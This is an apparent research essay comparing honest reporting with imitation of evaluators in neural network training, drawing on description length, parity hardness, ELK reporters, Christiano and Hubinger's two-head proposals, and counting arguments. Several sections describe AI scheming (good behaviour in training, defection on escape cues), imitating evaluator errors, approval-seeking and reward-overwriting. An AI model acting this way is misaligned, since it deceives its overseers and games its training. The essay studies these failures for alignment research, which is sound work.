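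Experiments show how much the choice of objective matters. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), networks learned to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The MDL objective produced a network with one unit and seven connections that predicted new strings as well as possible. Two standard penalties on large weights produced networks with six units and either 23 or 33 connections, and both networks predicted worse.

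Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when a search for networks starts from a perfect, hand-built one. They used six artificial languages, including matched brackets and a fragment of English. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. For one kind of bracket, the minimum description length (MDL) objective preserved the perfect network at 113 bits. With a penalty on squared weights, the search ended with a network of 1,140 bits whose loss on test strings was 10.7% above the optimum. For the fragment of English, the hand-built network was 870 bits long. MDL shortened it to 414 bits but raised the test loss to 2% above the optimum, while the search with no penalty ended 39% above it.

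They also trained three of the perfect networks by gradient descent, with the standard penalties or with none, and training moved all of them away from the perfect solution. A finite sample contains accidental patterns, and fitting them lowers the training loss slightly even when it makes the network worse. So a network that starts with a short, correct solution may lose it in further training. These were tiny recurrent networks, and the drift was small in some of the experiments that kept the architecture fixed.

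Gradient descent can't use the MDL objective directly. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code and 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) has a longer one. A small change in a weight can therefore change its code length abruptly. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the resulting surface around a perfect network and describes it as highly irregular and "hostile to gradient methods". So although description length is a good guide to which network will generalise, it is much worse at predicting which one gradient descent will reach.

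### Which kind of simplicity training favours

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a network's preference for simple functions comes mainly from its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. Very roughly, a random setting computes a given function of complexity K with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so simple functions occupy exponentially more of the parameter space. He also argues that training resembles drawing random settings until one fits the data. Together these claims would explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their data usually learn a pattern instead.

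Skalse says it is still unknown which measure of complexity K should be, because the supporting results hold for many measures at once. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something very close to that.

The test functions show that this account needs qualification, because a function can be simple and still be improbable. In Python, `sum(x) > 0` computes the majority from a list of inputs and takes about ten characters, or 80 bits. The rule would give it a share of about 2⁻⁸⁰, but symmetry limits its share to 2⁻¹⁰¹ in the network described above. The Levin bound, the theoretical result behind the rule, allows for this because it only sets an upper limit on the probability of a complex function. Carlsmith suspects that even this limit is not very informative, because any probability distribution can be turned into a code that gives probable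 functions short descriptions. He finds experiments more informative when they measure simplicity independently, for example by how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of outputs.

Training also differs from drawing networks at random on sparse parity. If someone drew random networks until one fitted several hundred examples of a ten-bit parity, that network might well compute the parity, though finding it would take astronomically long. Gradient descent usually fails to learn the parity in any reasonable time. So even if Skalse is right about circuits, a small circuit doesn't ensure that training will find the function.

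Skalse mainly disputes the claim that singular learning theory explains why networks generalise. A function with a low learning coefficient isn't necessarily simple. For example, a learner with one parameter w might predict (1 + w³)x⁴. At w = 0 it computes x⁴, and changing w by a small amount δ changes the prediction in proportion to δ³. At w = −1 it computes the constant 0, and the same change in w changes the prediction in proportion to δ. With squared error, the learning coefficient is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant, so x⁴ counts as simpler by this measure. Skalse makes the same point with a polynomial learner that has 15 parameters.

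Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the work on the local learning coefficient, replied in the comments on Skalse's essay. He wasn't sure about that particular polynomial, but he agreed that such learners exist. He argued that description length measures how much information it takes to specify a function in absolute terms, while the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting in a given model. Murfet also accepted that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks. They still disagree, mostly about which line of research will explain more.

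Lau and colleagues provide some evidence that the coefficient measures something useful. When they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated coefficient was lower and its accuracy on new images was higher. In most of these runs the training loss fell to almost zero, so they could not have seen the difference from the loss alone.

Others expect networks to favour programs made of small parts. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, states that any function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of functions with only a few inputs each, and that a sparse deep network can therefore represent it. He also claims that this structure makes such functions learnable in practice. Ten-bit parity has this structure, since it is a composition of nine two-bit products, but it is still hard to learn from final answers alone. Poggio's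 argument works better when the training data include the result of each small step, as in the earlier proofs about labelled intermediate results.

A related hypothesis, common among researchers at AI companies and those who reverse-engineer trained networks, is that deep learning searches for short programs built from reusable parts. In the best-known example, a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 first memorised its training pairs. Much later, it began to answer new pairs correctly as a trigonometric algorithm for addition formed in its weights. In an image classifier, researchers found units that detect cars by combining the outputs of units for windows, wheels and car bodies.

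Supporters of this hypothesis concede that it isn't yet a theory. Nobody has defined what a "program" is in a space of continuous parameters, where a network with some subroutine can change smoothly into one without it, with no natural boundary between the two programs. Nobody has explained how gradient descent could find short programs efficiently either, when general search methods take exponential time. Gradient descent sometimes fails to find them, as it does with parity, so a preference for short programs would also have to depend on which programs training can reach step by step.

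### Complexity for a model that already knows a lot

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent the concept of honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept uses at most a million parameters on average. Honesty could use more if other concepts use fewer, but even ten million parameters would be a hundred-thousandth of the model.

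More importantly, the model may have paid this cost already. A system that predicts human behaviour well needs some concept of honesty whether or not it is honest, and it probably needs concepts of approval and reward too. The relevant quantity is then conditional complexity: the number of bits needed to specify a behaviour to someone who already has the model's knowledge. If M is the model's knowledge and B the behaviour, then, up to small corrections,

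description length of M and B together = description length of M + description length of B given M.

The first term on the right is the same for all behaviours that use the same knowledge, so any difference between them must come from the second term.

That second term can be very small. If the behaviour is to report one of a million features that the model already represents, naming the feature takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the goals a model might pursue. Fifty bits are enough to name any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, and at one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He sees no obvious reason why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one. A network might store simple concepts where they are easier to look up, but this depends on how its memory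 works. Carlsmith distrusts the idea of pointers altogether and suggests that training may instead repurpose the parameters that represent a concept, in which case nobody can estimate well how much complexity is added.

A small conditional complexity doesn't guarantee that a behaviour is easy to learn either. Suppose the honest answer is the product of ten of the million features. Naming ten features takes about 178 bits, only 158 more than naming one, which is negligible beside a trillion parameters. A learner could find a single feature by checking a million correlations, but it might have to search about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten to find the product. Ease of learning therefore depends mostly on whether the model already represents the honest answer as one feature, or only represents the features from which someone could compute it.

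### Honesty and reward-following under each measure

In the vault example, the correction limits how far honesty and imitation can differ on several measures. If they disagree on a share e of all combinations of n inputs, their average sensitivities differ by at most 2en. This is because flipping a bit can affect the two policies differently only if they disagree before or after the flip, and each situation where they disagree has n neighbours. With 101 inputs and disagreement in 1% of cases, the difference is at most about 2. If the imitation were a majority vote with an average sensitivity of 8, honesty's would lie between about 6 and 10.

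A circuit for either policy can be turned into a circuit for the other by adding gates that compute the correction and one more that applies it. In the case where seven safeguards fail and a thief then has ten chances to swap the diamond, six gates check the safeguards, nine compute the parity of the swaps, one combines these results, and one applies the correction. The smallest circuits for the two policies therefore differ by at most 17 gates. Naming the relevant inputs among 100 takes about 77 bits, so the policies' description lengths differ by at most about that much plus the length of a short fixed program. These limits apply in both directions, so they don't show which policy is simpler. The function these 17 gates compute is still the hardest part of the problem to learn.

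Reward-following can look simple on one measure and complex on another. "Choose the action with the highest predicted score" is a short instruction for a system that can already predict scores, but following it may be slow, because a system with 1,000 possible actions has to make 1,000 predictions unless it has learned a shortcut. A policy that does the intended task directly may take longer to describe but run faster. The average sensitivity of reward-following depends on the grader. If one input indicates a bug that lets the system overwrite its reward, flipping that input can change a reward-follower's action without changing the intended action, but only in situations where the system could exploit the bug.

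Computing the degree requires first encoding the actions as bits, and different encodings can give different answers. The parameter count and the learning coefficient require actual networks that follow each policy.

### Why no one can compute the values yet

To compare the two behaviours, researchers would first have to fix the questions, the correct answers and the inputs, as the discussion of degree showed. For description length they would also have to fix a programming language, and that choice can determine which behaviour is simpler. Imitation is a one-line program in a language with a built-in command for "what would a person say?", and honesty is a one-line program in a language with a built-in command for "what is true?" Conditioning on a model's knowledge replaces this arbitrary choice with a factual question, but answering it requires a list of what the model represents and how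 accessible each item is, which nobody has for a large language model.

Any measure of complexity that tolerates errors depends on the data distribution. How long a program must be to be right in every situation doesn't depend on which situations are common. But if the program may be wrong in 1% of cases, a short imitation of honesty may be accurate enough under one distribution and not under another.

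Even with all these choices fixed, some values would remain unknown. No algorithm can compute the description length of every function, because it would have to rule out all shorter programs, including some that run for a long time and may never stop. Writing a program that produces a behaviour gives only an upper bound on the behaviour's description length. Finding the smallest circuit is possible in principle but impractical for all but tiny functions. Theorists know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier upper bound for networks with one hidden layer is far from the known value in some cases.

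Researchers can still estimate a learning coefficient for a trained network by disturbing its parameters slightly many times and measuring the average rise in loss. To compare honesty with imitation this way, they would need one network of each kind and a reliable way to tell them apart in situations people can't judge. In a toy version of the vault, they could build both networks by hand, as Abudy and colleagues built some of their perfect networks, and they would know the right answer in every case.

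## What have researchers argued about whether honesty or imitation is simpler?

No one can yet compute how complex honesty and imitation are, so researchers have relied on arguments to compare them. Most of these arguments concern description length or how well each policy fits the training labels. Few address whether gradient descent could find the favored policy, so each argument has to be checked again using learnability as the measure.

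### The optimistic view

Many machine learning researchers expect models to learn honesty rather than imitation. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that he had discussed alignment with machine learning researchers for seven years, and that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to get smart models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss function.

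The argument that honesty is simpler starts with a system that does its task well and therefore has a good model of the world. If there is a simple way to translate this model into ordinary language, and training favours simple policies among those that score well, then training on questions people can answer should also produce honest answers to questions they can't. "Answer as well as you can" sounds like a shorter rule than "work out what the evaluator would say", because the second also requires knowing how the evaluator goes wrong.

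Simplicity here means description length, and the premise that translation is simple is doubtful. The English sentence is short only for a listener who already knows how to connect its words to the world. A short rule can also be hard to learn, as the ten-bit parity shows. If simplicity instead means ease of learning, the argument depends mostly on whether the system already represents the honest answer as a single feature.

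### Errors in the labels

One of Christiano's reasons for pessimism is about training loss rather than simplicity. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, a policy that copies them gets a lower loss than an honest one, so training should end up with imitation.

If the evaluator mislabels 1% of examples in a predictable way, an imitator can match every label, while an honest reporter contradicts one in 100. Even if the honest reporter states each answer with 99% confidence, the confidence that minimises its loss, it loses about 0.08 bits per example, whether honesty has degree 1 or degree 100. Even if honesty were 9,000 bits shorter than imitation, a learner that minimised total description length would switch to imitation after about 111,000 examples.

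Comparing honesty and imitation by learnability instead of description length doesn't change the difference in their loss, but training may not reach the lower loss. To imitate the evaluator, a network that already answers honestly has to learn when the evaluator errs. An imitating network would need to learn the same correction to become honest. If the evaluator errs whenever the footage is blurry, the network can learn this from a single feature. If the errors depend on the parity of ten out of 100 inputs, imitation still has the lower loss, but gradient descent is unlikely to find it. If the errors are random, no policy can predict them, so imitation has no advantage on new examples.

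Christiano concluded that developers who keep collecting data that contains uncorrected mistakes will eventually get imitation, however strongly training favours honesty. This holds for a learner that can find any pattern given enough data, but for gradient descent, the mistakes must also be learnable.

### The cost of translation

Christiano's other reason is that imitation can reuse what the model already has. An AI system that makes money for its owner probably has to predict what people will do. If it can predict people, it can predict how they would answer a question, and it only has to output that prediction to imitate them. Honesty requires connecting the system's own concepts to human words, and natural language contains many arbitrary facts that no short rule captures.

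This is an argument about conditional description length. To illustrate, Christiano supposed that the world model takes a trillion bits, the imitating output step another 1,000, and the honest one 10,000. The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the whole model, but if each extra bit halves a policy's probability, honesty is less likely than imitation by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

Learnability can reverse this ranking. Suppose the 10,000 bits are a dictionary of 1,000 entries, each linking one feature to one word. A network can learn each entry separately, from the examples that use that word, and every correct entry lowers the loss a little. A long translation can be easy to learn if it is made of many small, independent pieces. Whether translation has this form doesn't affect Christiano's argument, but it does affect what the argument implies for gradient descent.

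### The direct translator and the human simulator

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues made both policies concrete by assuming that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and the reasoner uses it to infer the likely values of unknown variables from known ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in the room, while the human's might have one variable for where the diamond is.

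The direct translator works out what a person should believe by computing each variable in the human's net from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, for example, it searches the points in the room for the one that holds a diamond and converts its coordinates into "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the footage and the list of actions from the predictor, enters them into a copy of the human's net and infers what a person would believe.

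Christiano and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator when both reporters fit every label. For each penalty they considered, they tried to describe a possible situation in which it would fail.

| What training penalises | Why the translator might win | How the penalty could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs the whole human model | If the predictor is large enough, the definitions take more space than the human model |
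| Computation time | The translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached | If the training questions are easy for people, simulating a person is cheaper than searching a huge predictor |
| Reliance on late steps of the prediction | The predictor works out that a theft occurs before it works out the final footage | A robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is |
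| Compatibility with many predictors | Changing the predictor's variables breaks the translator but not the simulator | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense if it finds another |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | The simulator reports tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where people couldn't see it | A more elaborate simulator can give answers that look consistent, possibly with less computation than translation takes |

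The complexity row shows why there may be no general answer about which policy is simpler. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's length grows with the distance between human concepts and the predictor's. The translator might be the shorter of the two if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but much longer if it represents the world as atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which simulating people would be too slow.

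These counterexamples show what could happen but don't establish what usually happens. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they kept looking if they found even one plausible way a method could fail.

Their examples also show how translation could involve a parity. In one, the translator checks whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If each variable is either +1 or −1, the two are equal exactly when their product is +1, so the check is a parity of two inputs. This parity isn't difficult to learn, because 1,000 variables form only 499,500 pairs. By the leap conjecture, a network also needs about as many steps for a product of two inputs as for a single input, ignoring constants. If the translator had to multiply ten variables, learning the product from final answers would probably be hopeless. The simulator could have the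 same problem, since a person may also reach a verdict by combining several clues.

*ELK prize results*, from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, discusses another idea close to Fourier analysis. Training would reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change easily when the predictor's internal state changes. In effect, this would favour high sensitivity, on the assumption that honest answers depend on more of the predictor's state than imitative answers do.

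A dishonest reporter can also satisfy this condition by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers then vary with the state but give no information about what really happened. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is too. Rewarding sensitivity therefore doesn't select for honesty, even if honesty has high sensitivity.

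### Christiano's proposal to make honesty pay for itself

In 2021 Christiano also proposed a way to cancel imitation's advantage in description length. An honest model that predicts people stores the meaning of human language twice, once in its rules for translating its internal states into language and once in its model of how people speak. If the translation rules came first, the model could use them to fill in part of its model of people, so the bits used for translation would reduce the number needed elsewhere.

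His method gives the model two output steps, called heads, which share one world model. One head answers honestly and the other imitates a person. The first stage fixes both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out the part about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on training questions that people answer correctly.

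With his illustrative figures, and N for the trillion bits of the world model, the first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally cost N/2. But if only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible models of people uses language correctly, the condition supplies 10,000 of those bits for free. The total is then

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits,

the same as for a model that only imitates.

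This makes the two policies equally long but doesn't favour honesty. To favour it, Christiano suggested adding cases in which a more careful labelling process catches the ordinary one's mistakes. A policy that imitates the ordinary labels would then no longer fit the data. One that imitates the careful process still would, so he also had to assume that imitating the careful process takes more bits, say 2,000 instead of 1,000. He called his assumptions somewhat heroic, and in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded, although he remained fairly optimistic that some approach could.

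Christiano acknowledged that the method leaves the hard part to the learning algorithm. Sampling random models of people until one met a condition with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be infeasible, so training would have to reduce the disagreement between the heads step by step. This is feasible if each correct piece of language use reduces the disagreement a little. If the disagreement stayed constant until every piece was right, as the error does with a parity, gradient descent would have no slope to follow. The method would save the same number of bits in both cases.

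### Hubinger's two-stage formalisation

Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on this proposal, stated it more exactly in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). In his version, both policies use the same world model W and the same procedure for deducing statements from it, and differ only in how they turn those statements into an answer. The honest step, f⁺, translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back. The imitating step, f⁻, treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers *a* to this question".

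If K(f | W) is the conditional description length of a step given W, a preference for short descriptions favours imitation when

K(f⁻ | W) < K(f⁺ | W).

Hubinger thought it plausible that the two sides are about equal, because a world model that includes people should already contain most of what f⁺ needs to know about language. But he gave two situations in which they wouldn't be. If W represents people as collections of neurons, the meanings of words may be hard to extract from it. And if W represents how people use language together with their biases, the simplest way to reuse that information also copies the biases, so the supposedly honest step becomes an imitation.

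He then tested the two-stage method by alternating between a defender, who argues that the honest model is cheap enough, and an attacker, who looks for a cheaper dishonest one. In one version, the heads must agree on every question that the modelled person should understand. Checking for understanding takes bits too, so honesty is competitive only if

bits saved by the condition ≥ K(f⁺) + K(check for understanding).

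The saving is the number of bits in the simplest model of a person that meets the condition, and Hubinger found that a very simple model meets it. If the modelled person understands nothing, there are no questions on which the heads have to agree, so the condition rules out almost nothing and saves almost no bits. He considered this problem basically fatal to that version. An imitating model can also use the second stage, for example by requiring its world model to predict one half of each input from the other half, and may save more bits that way.

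A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a more basic objection. If the heads have to compute the same function on everything they could receive from the world model, the two-stage procedure amounts to drawing two heads at random until they match. The probability of ending up with a given function is then the square of its original probability, so the procedure would double the existing preference for short heads. With Christiano's figures, imitation's lead would grow from 9,000 bits to 18,000.

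Hubinger replied that the heads are different functions and agree only when their inputs come from a correct model of people. The first stage fixes both heads, so the second stage has to find a model of people that makes them agree. The commenter then asked whether such a system would be limited to answering as well as a person. Hubinger answered that the heads must agree only on questions the person understands. They concluded that the point in dispute was whether the inequality above holds. The commenter still saw no intuitive reason why it should, and was content to leave the question open.

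The exchange is about which models have short descriptions, and the inequality has no direct counterpart for learnability. Its terms add up because a model's description consists of parts, but the difficulty of learning isn't additive in this way. Two features can each be easy to find while their product is harder to find.

### Do counting arguments say anything?

Another kind of argument is based on counting the goals an AI could end up with. Carlsmith discussed it in connection with scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to the argument, very many goals could lead an AI to scheme, few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, and an AI with any of these goals would score well in training. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

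The same reasoning applies to honesty. If 20 yes-or-no questions lie outside the training data, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to answer them, and only one is fully honest. Someone who considers all of these equally likely will conclude that full honesty is extremely unlikely.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this form of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They applied it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and each pair could have any of 19,999 sums. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples is therefore wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Real networks can also learn such bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but do no better than chance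 on new data, and these networks were close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all outcomes equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. In the example with 20 questions, honesty has a probability of one in a million if each function is a separate outcome, and one half if the only outcomes are "honest" and "not honest".

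In the comments, Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. He argued that a proper count starts from long strings of random bits that a computer reads as programs. If a function needs only 100 bits, the remaining bits can take any value, so one string in 2¹⁰⁰ produces that function, compared with one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a function that needs 1,000 bits. Counted this way, simple functions account for most of the strings, and the method correctly predicts that networks generalise.

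Belrose answered that this count builds in a strong preference for short programs and no longer expresses indifference. She also denied that it describes neural networks, whose training adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size circuit and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he could adapt the count to fixed-size programs. He agreed that programs are a poor model of networks in some respects, but thought arguing without any formal model was even riskier. Belrose thought using an obviously wrong model was worse than having no model.

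Despite the tone of the exchange, neither side thought that counting functions with equal weight predicts what training will produce, and both appealed to what training favours. The ten-bit parity also exposes a weakness in Hubinger's count, because the function accounts for a large share of the random strings and gradient descent still can't find it. However, refuting a counting argument only removes one reason to expect scheming. Belrose and Pope went further and put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. Supporting that estimate requires evidence about what training does favour.

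Part of Belrose and Pope's evidence is similar to an argument about degree. Networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it detects subtle cues that it could escape, so they concluded that this bias counts against scheming.

How much a preference for simplicity penalises a schemer depends on the measure of simplicity. Suppose a schemer changes its behaviour only when 20 inputs each have a particular value, which happens about once in a million cases. This adds at most about 0.00004 to its average sensitivity, so a preference for low average sensitivity would hardly penalise it. But the change has degree 20, so a network with minimum-degree bias would not learn it if the training data never required it.

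The same preference could also favor imitation over honesty. If two scenes look identical on camera but only one camera has been tampered with, imitation gives the same answer for both scenes, while the honest answers differ. As with degree, the preference can favor honesty instead if the network's inputs already include the truth.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.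 By analogy, the probability of a goal or policy has no definite value until someone describes the process that selects it.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling, unless someone built in a preference for them. The reply was that most possible DNA sequences don't produce legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. The important question is how hard it is to create a selection process that favours the desired trait. For honesty, that depends on gradient descent and the training data.

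Experiments can answer such questions in simple cases. A commenter on the post by Belrose and Pope mentioned an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin instead. An enormous number of other rules also fitted those episodes, but training didn't select one of them.

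### Saying what the user believes

A recent introductory essay, *What Values May an AI Learn?*, compares honesty with a very similar rival. Its example is a chatbot with a separate part, the critic, that learns to predict how much reward a person will give a proposed answer. The critic can read the internal computations of another part, which models the conversation and predicts the person's response.

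That model contains estimates of what is true and of what the person thinks is true. It probably also compares the proposed answer with both, because each comparison helps to predict the response. The critic could reward answers that match the truth, or answers that match what the person believes. The two rules are about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better whenever the person is mistaken. The essay concludes that the second rule would displace honesty, or that the critic might never learn honesty.

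This argument doesn't depend on the analogy with parity. Let s be +1 if the proposed answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let t and a stand for the truth and what the person believes, as before. The honest comparison is the product st, and the approval comparison is sa. Both have degree 2, so neither is simpler by degree. If the model has already computed both comparisons, each is a single feature for the critic.

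Suppose the critic's score is a weighted sum of st and sa, both weights start at zero, and the reward is exactly sa. If the person is mistaken 1% of the time, the two comparisons have a correlation of 0.98. Gradient descent then corrects the sum of the weights at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.98, and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.98, which is 99 times slower. For a long time, both weights are therefore about one half, and the critic's score favors neither truth nor belief when they conflict. Much later, the weight on sa approaches one and the weight on st approaches zero.

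So the conclusion still holds when we consider learnability, but mainly because approval fits the reward better. One remedy the essay suggests is to let the critic learn good values early and then stop training it. In this example, stopping early produces a critic with mixed values, because honesty is never ahead of approval. Stopping early would work better if the model represented the truth more strongly than the person's beliefs.

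The essay presents the chatbot as a toy example. Its critic learns from scratch, whereas current language models have no separate critic and start from a large amount of human writing. According to the essay, this probably helps explain why these models mostly behave well.

### Goals and errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result about inferring what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things: a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a pair that satisfies

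p(R) = π.

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may want tea and choose rationally, want coffee but always choose the worst available option, or have no preference and order tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't be relied on to identify the true explanation. Given a program for π, a few more bits are enough to define a perfectly rational planner whose goal is to do whatever π does, a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite goal, or a planner that ignores goals and carries out π. No pair of planner and goal that explains π can be much shorter than π, because the pair can be used to compute π. These three explanations are therefore all within a fixed number of bits of the shortest possible one. The true explanation may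 well be longer, because it also contains information about which actions were mistakes.

An evaluator's labels resemble the behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, because they combine the truth with the evaluator's errors. The simplest account of the labels alone may treat every verdict as correct, as an imitation does. But the parallel is incomplete, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has only the behaviour. A predictor learns from people's verdicts and also from camera footage and later events, which contain traces of the facts about a diamond. Developers can also check some answers independently.

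Their argument has two parts, and learnability affects them differently. The first is that many pairs of goals and planners fit the same behaviour perfectly, which is true under any measure of simplicity. The second is that these pairs have nearly the same length, but this applies to programs, where a few extra bits don't matter. Gradient descent might strongly favour one explanation because of the network's architecture or existing features. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but nothing suggests that gradient descent would favour the true explanation.

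### Has anyone applied parity hardness to honesty?

No one is known to have argued that honesty is hard to learn because it resembles a parity. A preprint search for work connecting the hardness of parity with honest or deceptive policies returned only one paper about parities, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), which is unrelated to honesty. It is about training models to reason by showing them part of a worked solution. If the task includes parities of three bits and the training reveals one bit of each, the model only has to learn parities of two bits, which takes far fewer examples.

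A single search is weak evidence that no such argument exists, and someone may have made it in different terms. The closest arguments about honesty, imitation and scheming are Belrose and Pope's remark about low-frequency functions and the Alignment Research Center's discussion of rewarding sensitive answers. Neither specifies a set of inputs or estimates a Fourier coefficient.

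## Can the degree of a behaviour be measured in a language model?

People have argued about whether honesty or imitation is simpler without measuring the Fourier coefficients of either. Researchers have estimated these coefficients for language models on other tasks, such as judging film reviews. The same methods could be applied to honesty, but they describe how a trained model responds to variations of one prompt, which is much narrower than a policy for answering every question.

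### Turning a prompt into +1 and −1 inputs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of the six words is an input, equal to +1 if the word is kept and −1 if a placeholder replaces it. For each of the 64 combinations, the researchers can record the model's score for "positive review". If a model writes text instead of choosing a label, they record how probable its original answer remains after the masking. The resulting function of six inputs has a Fourier expansion like any other. Its outputs are real numbers, so the squared coefficients add up to the average squared output instead of 1.

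Suppose an idealised model gives a score of +1 when the input contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −1 when it contains only one of them. The score is the product of those two inputs, a parity of two words. Neither word has any effect on average, so a method that rates words one at a time would miss their joint effect, but Kang and colleagues' method finds the pair.

A researcher can try every combination when there are six words, but 100 words have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the researcher must estimate the coefficients from a sample.

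### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that the large ones belong to small products. It starts by choosing eight random groups of words and switching the groups on and off in every combination, which gives 256 masks. Two products that share an odd number of words with exactly the same groups always change sign together, so SPEX can measure only the sum of their coefficients from these masks. The products therefore fall into 256 bins, and if few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

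SPEX identifies the product in such a bin by repeating the 256 masks several times, each time with a different set of words flipped in every mask. The bin's value changes sign if the product contains an odd number of the flipped words. SPEX takes the sets from an error-correcting code, which can recover a message from a noisy signal, so the pattern of sign changes shows which words the product contains. It then subtracts that product from the other bins, which may leave another product alone in its bin, and continues until it finds no more.

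For a text of 467 to 973 words, the code needs 50 such sets. SPEX also uses the unflipped masks and repeats the procedure with three choices of groups, so it calls the model 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 times. By comparison, a 900-word text has nearly five trillion products of five words. SPEX saves no calls on very short texts, because trying all 16,384 masks of a 14-word text takes fewer calls than the 21,504 that SPEX would use.

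SPEX can be this efficient, even though parities are hard to learn, because it chooses its own inputs, while a network in training is given its examples. Anyone who can choose the inputs can find a ten-bit parity among 100 bits with 101 queries, by flipping each bit in turn and seeing whether the output changes. A product that is easy to detect in a trained model may therefore have been very hard to learn.

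SPEX can also miss large products. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues set the code to correct up to five errors, which roughly limits the products SPEX can recover to five words. Larger products would appear only as variation that the fitted function does not explain.

### How much the low-degree terms explain

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged film reviews. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, answered questions from the HotpotQA and DROP datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting over a paragraph. The inputs were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks.

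For short texts, the researchers could also fit every product up to a given size. The table gives the share of the variation in the model's output that each fit explained on random masks. Apart from estimation error, this equals the share of the non-constant weight at degrees up to that size.

| Text | Degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
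| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |

The classifier comes close to scoring each word separately and adding up the scores. The question-answering model doesn't, probably because a sentence from one article often helps only if the model also sees a sentence from another. Questions about honesty that require people to combine several pieces of evidence might resemble HotpotQA more than film reviews.

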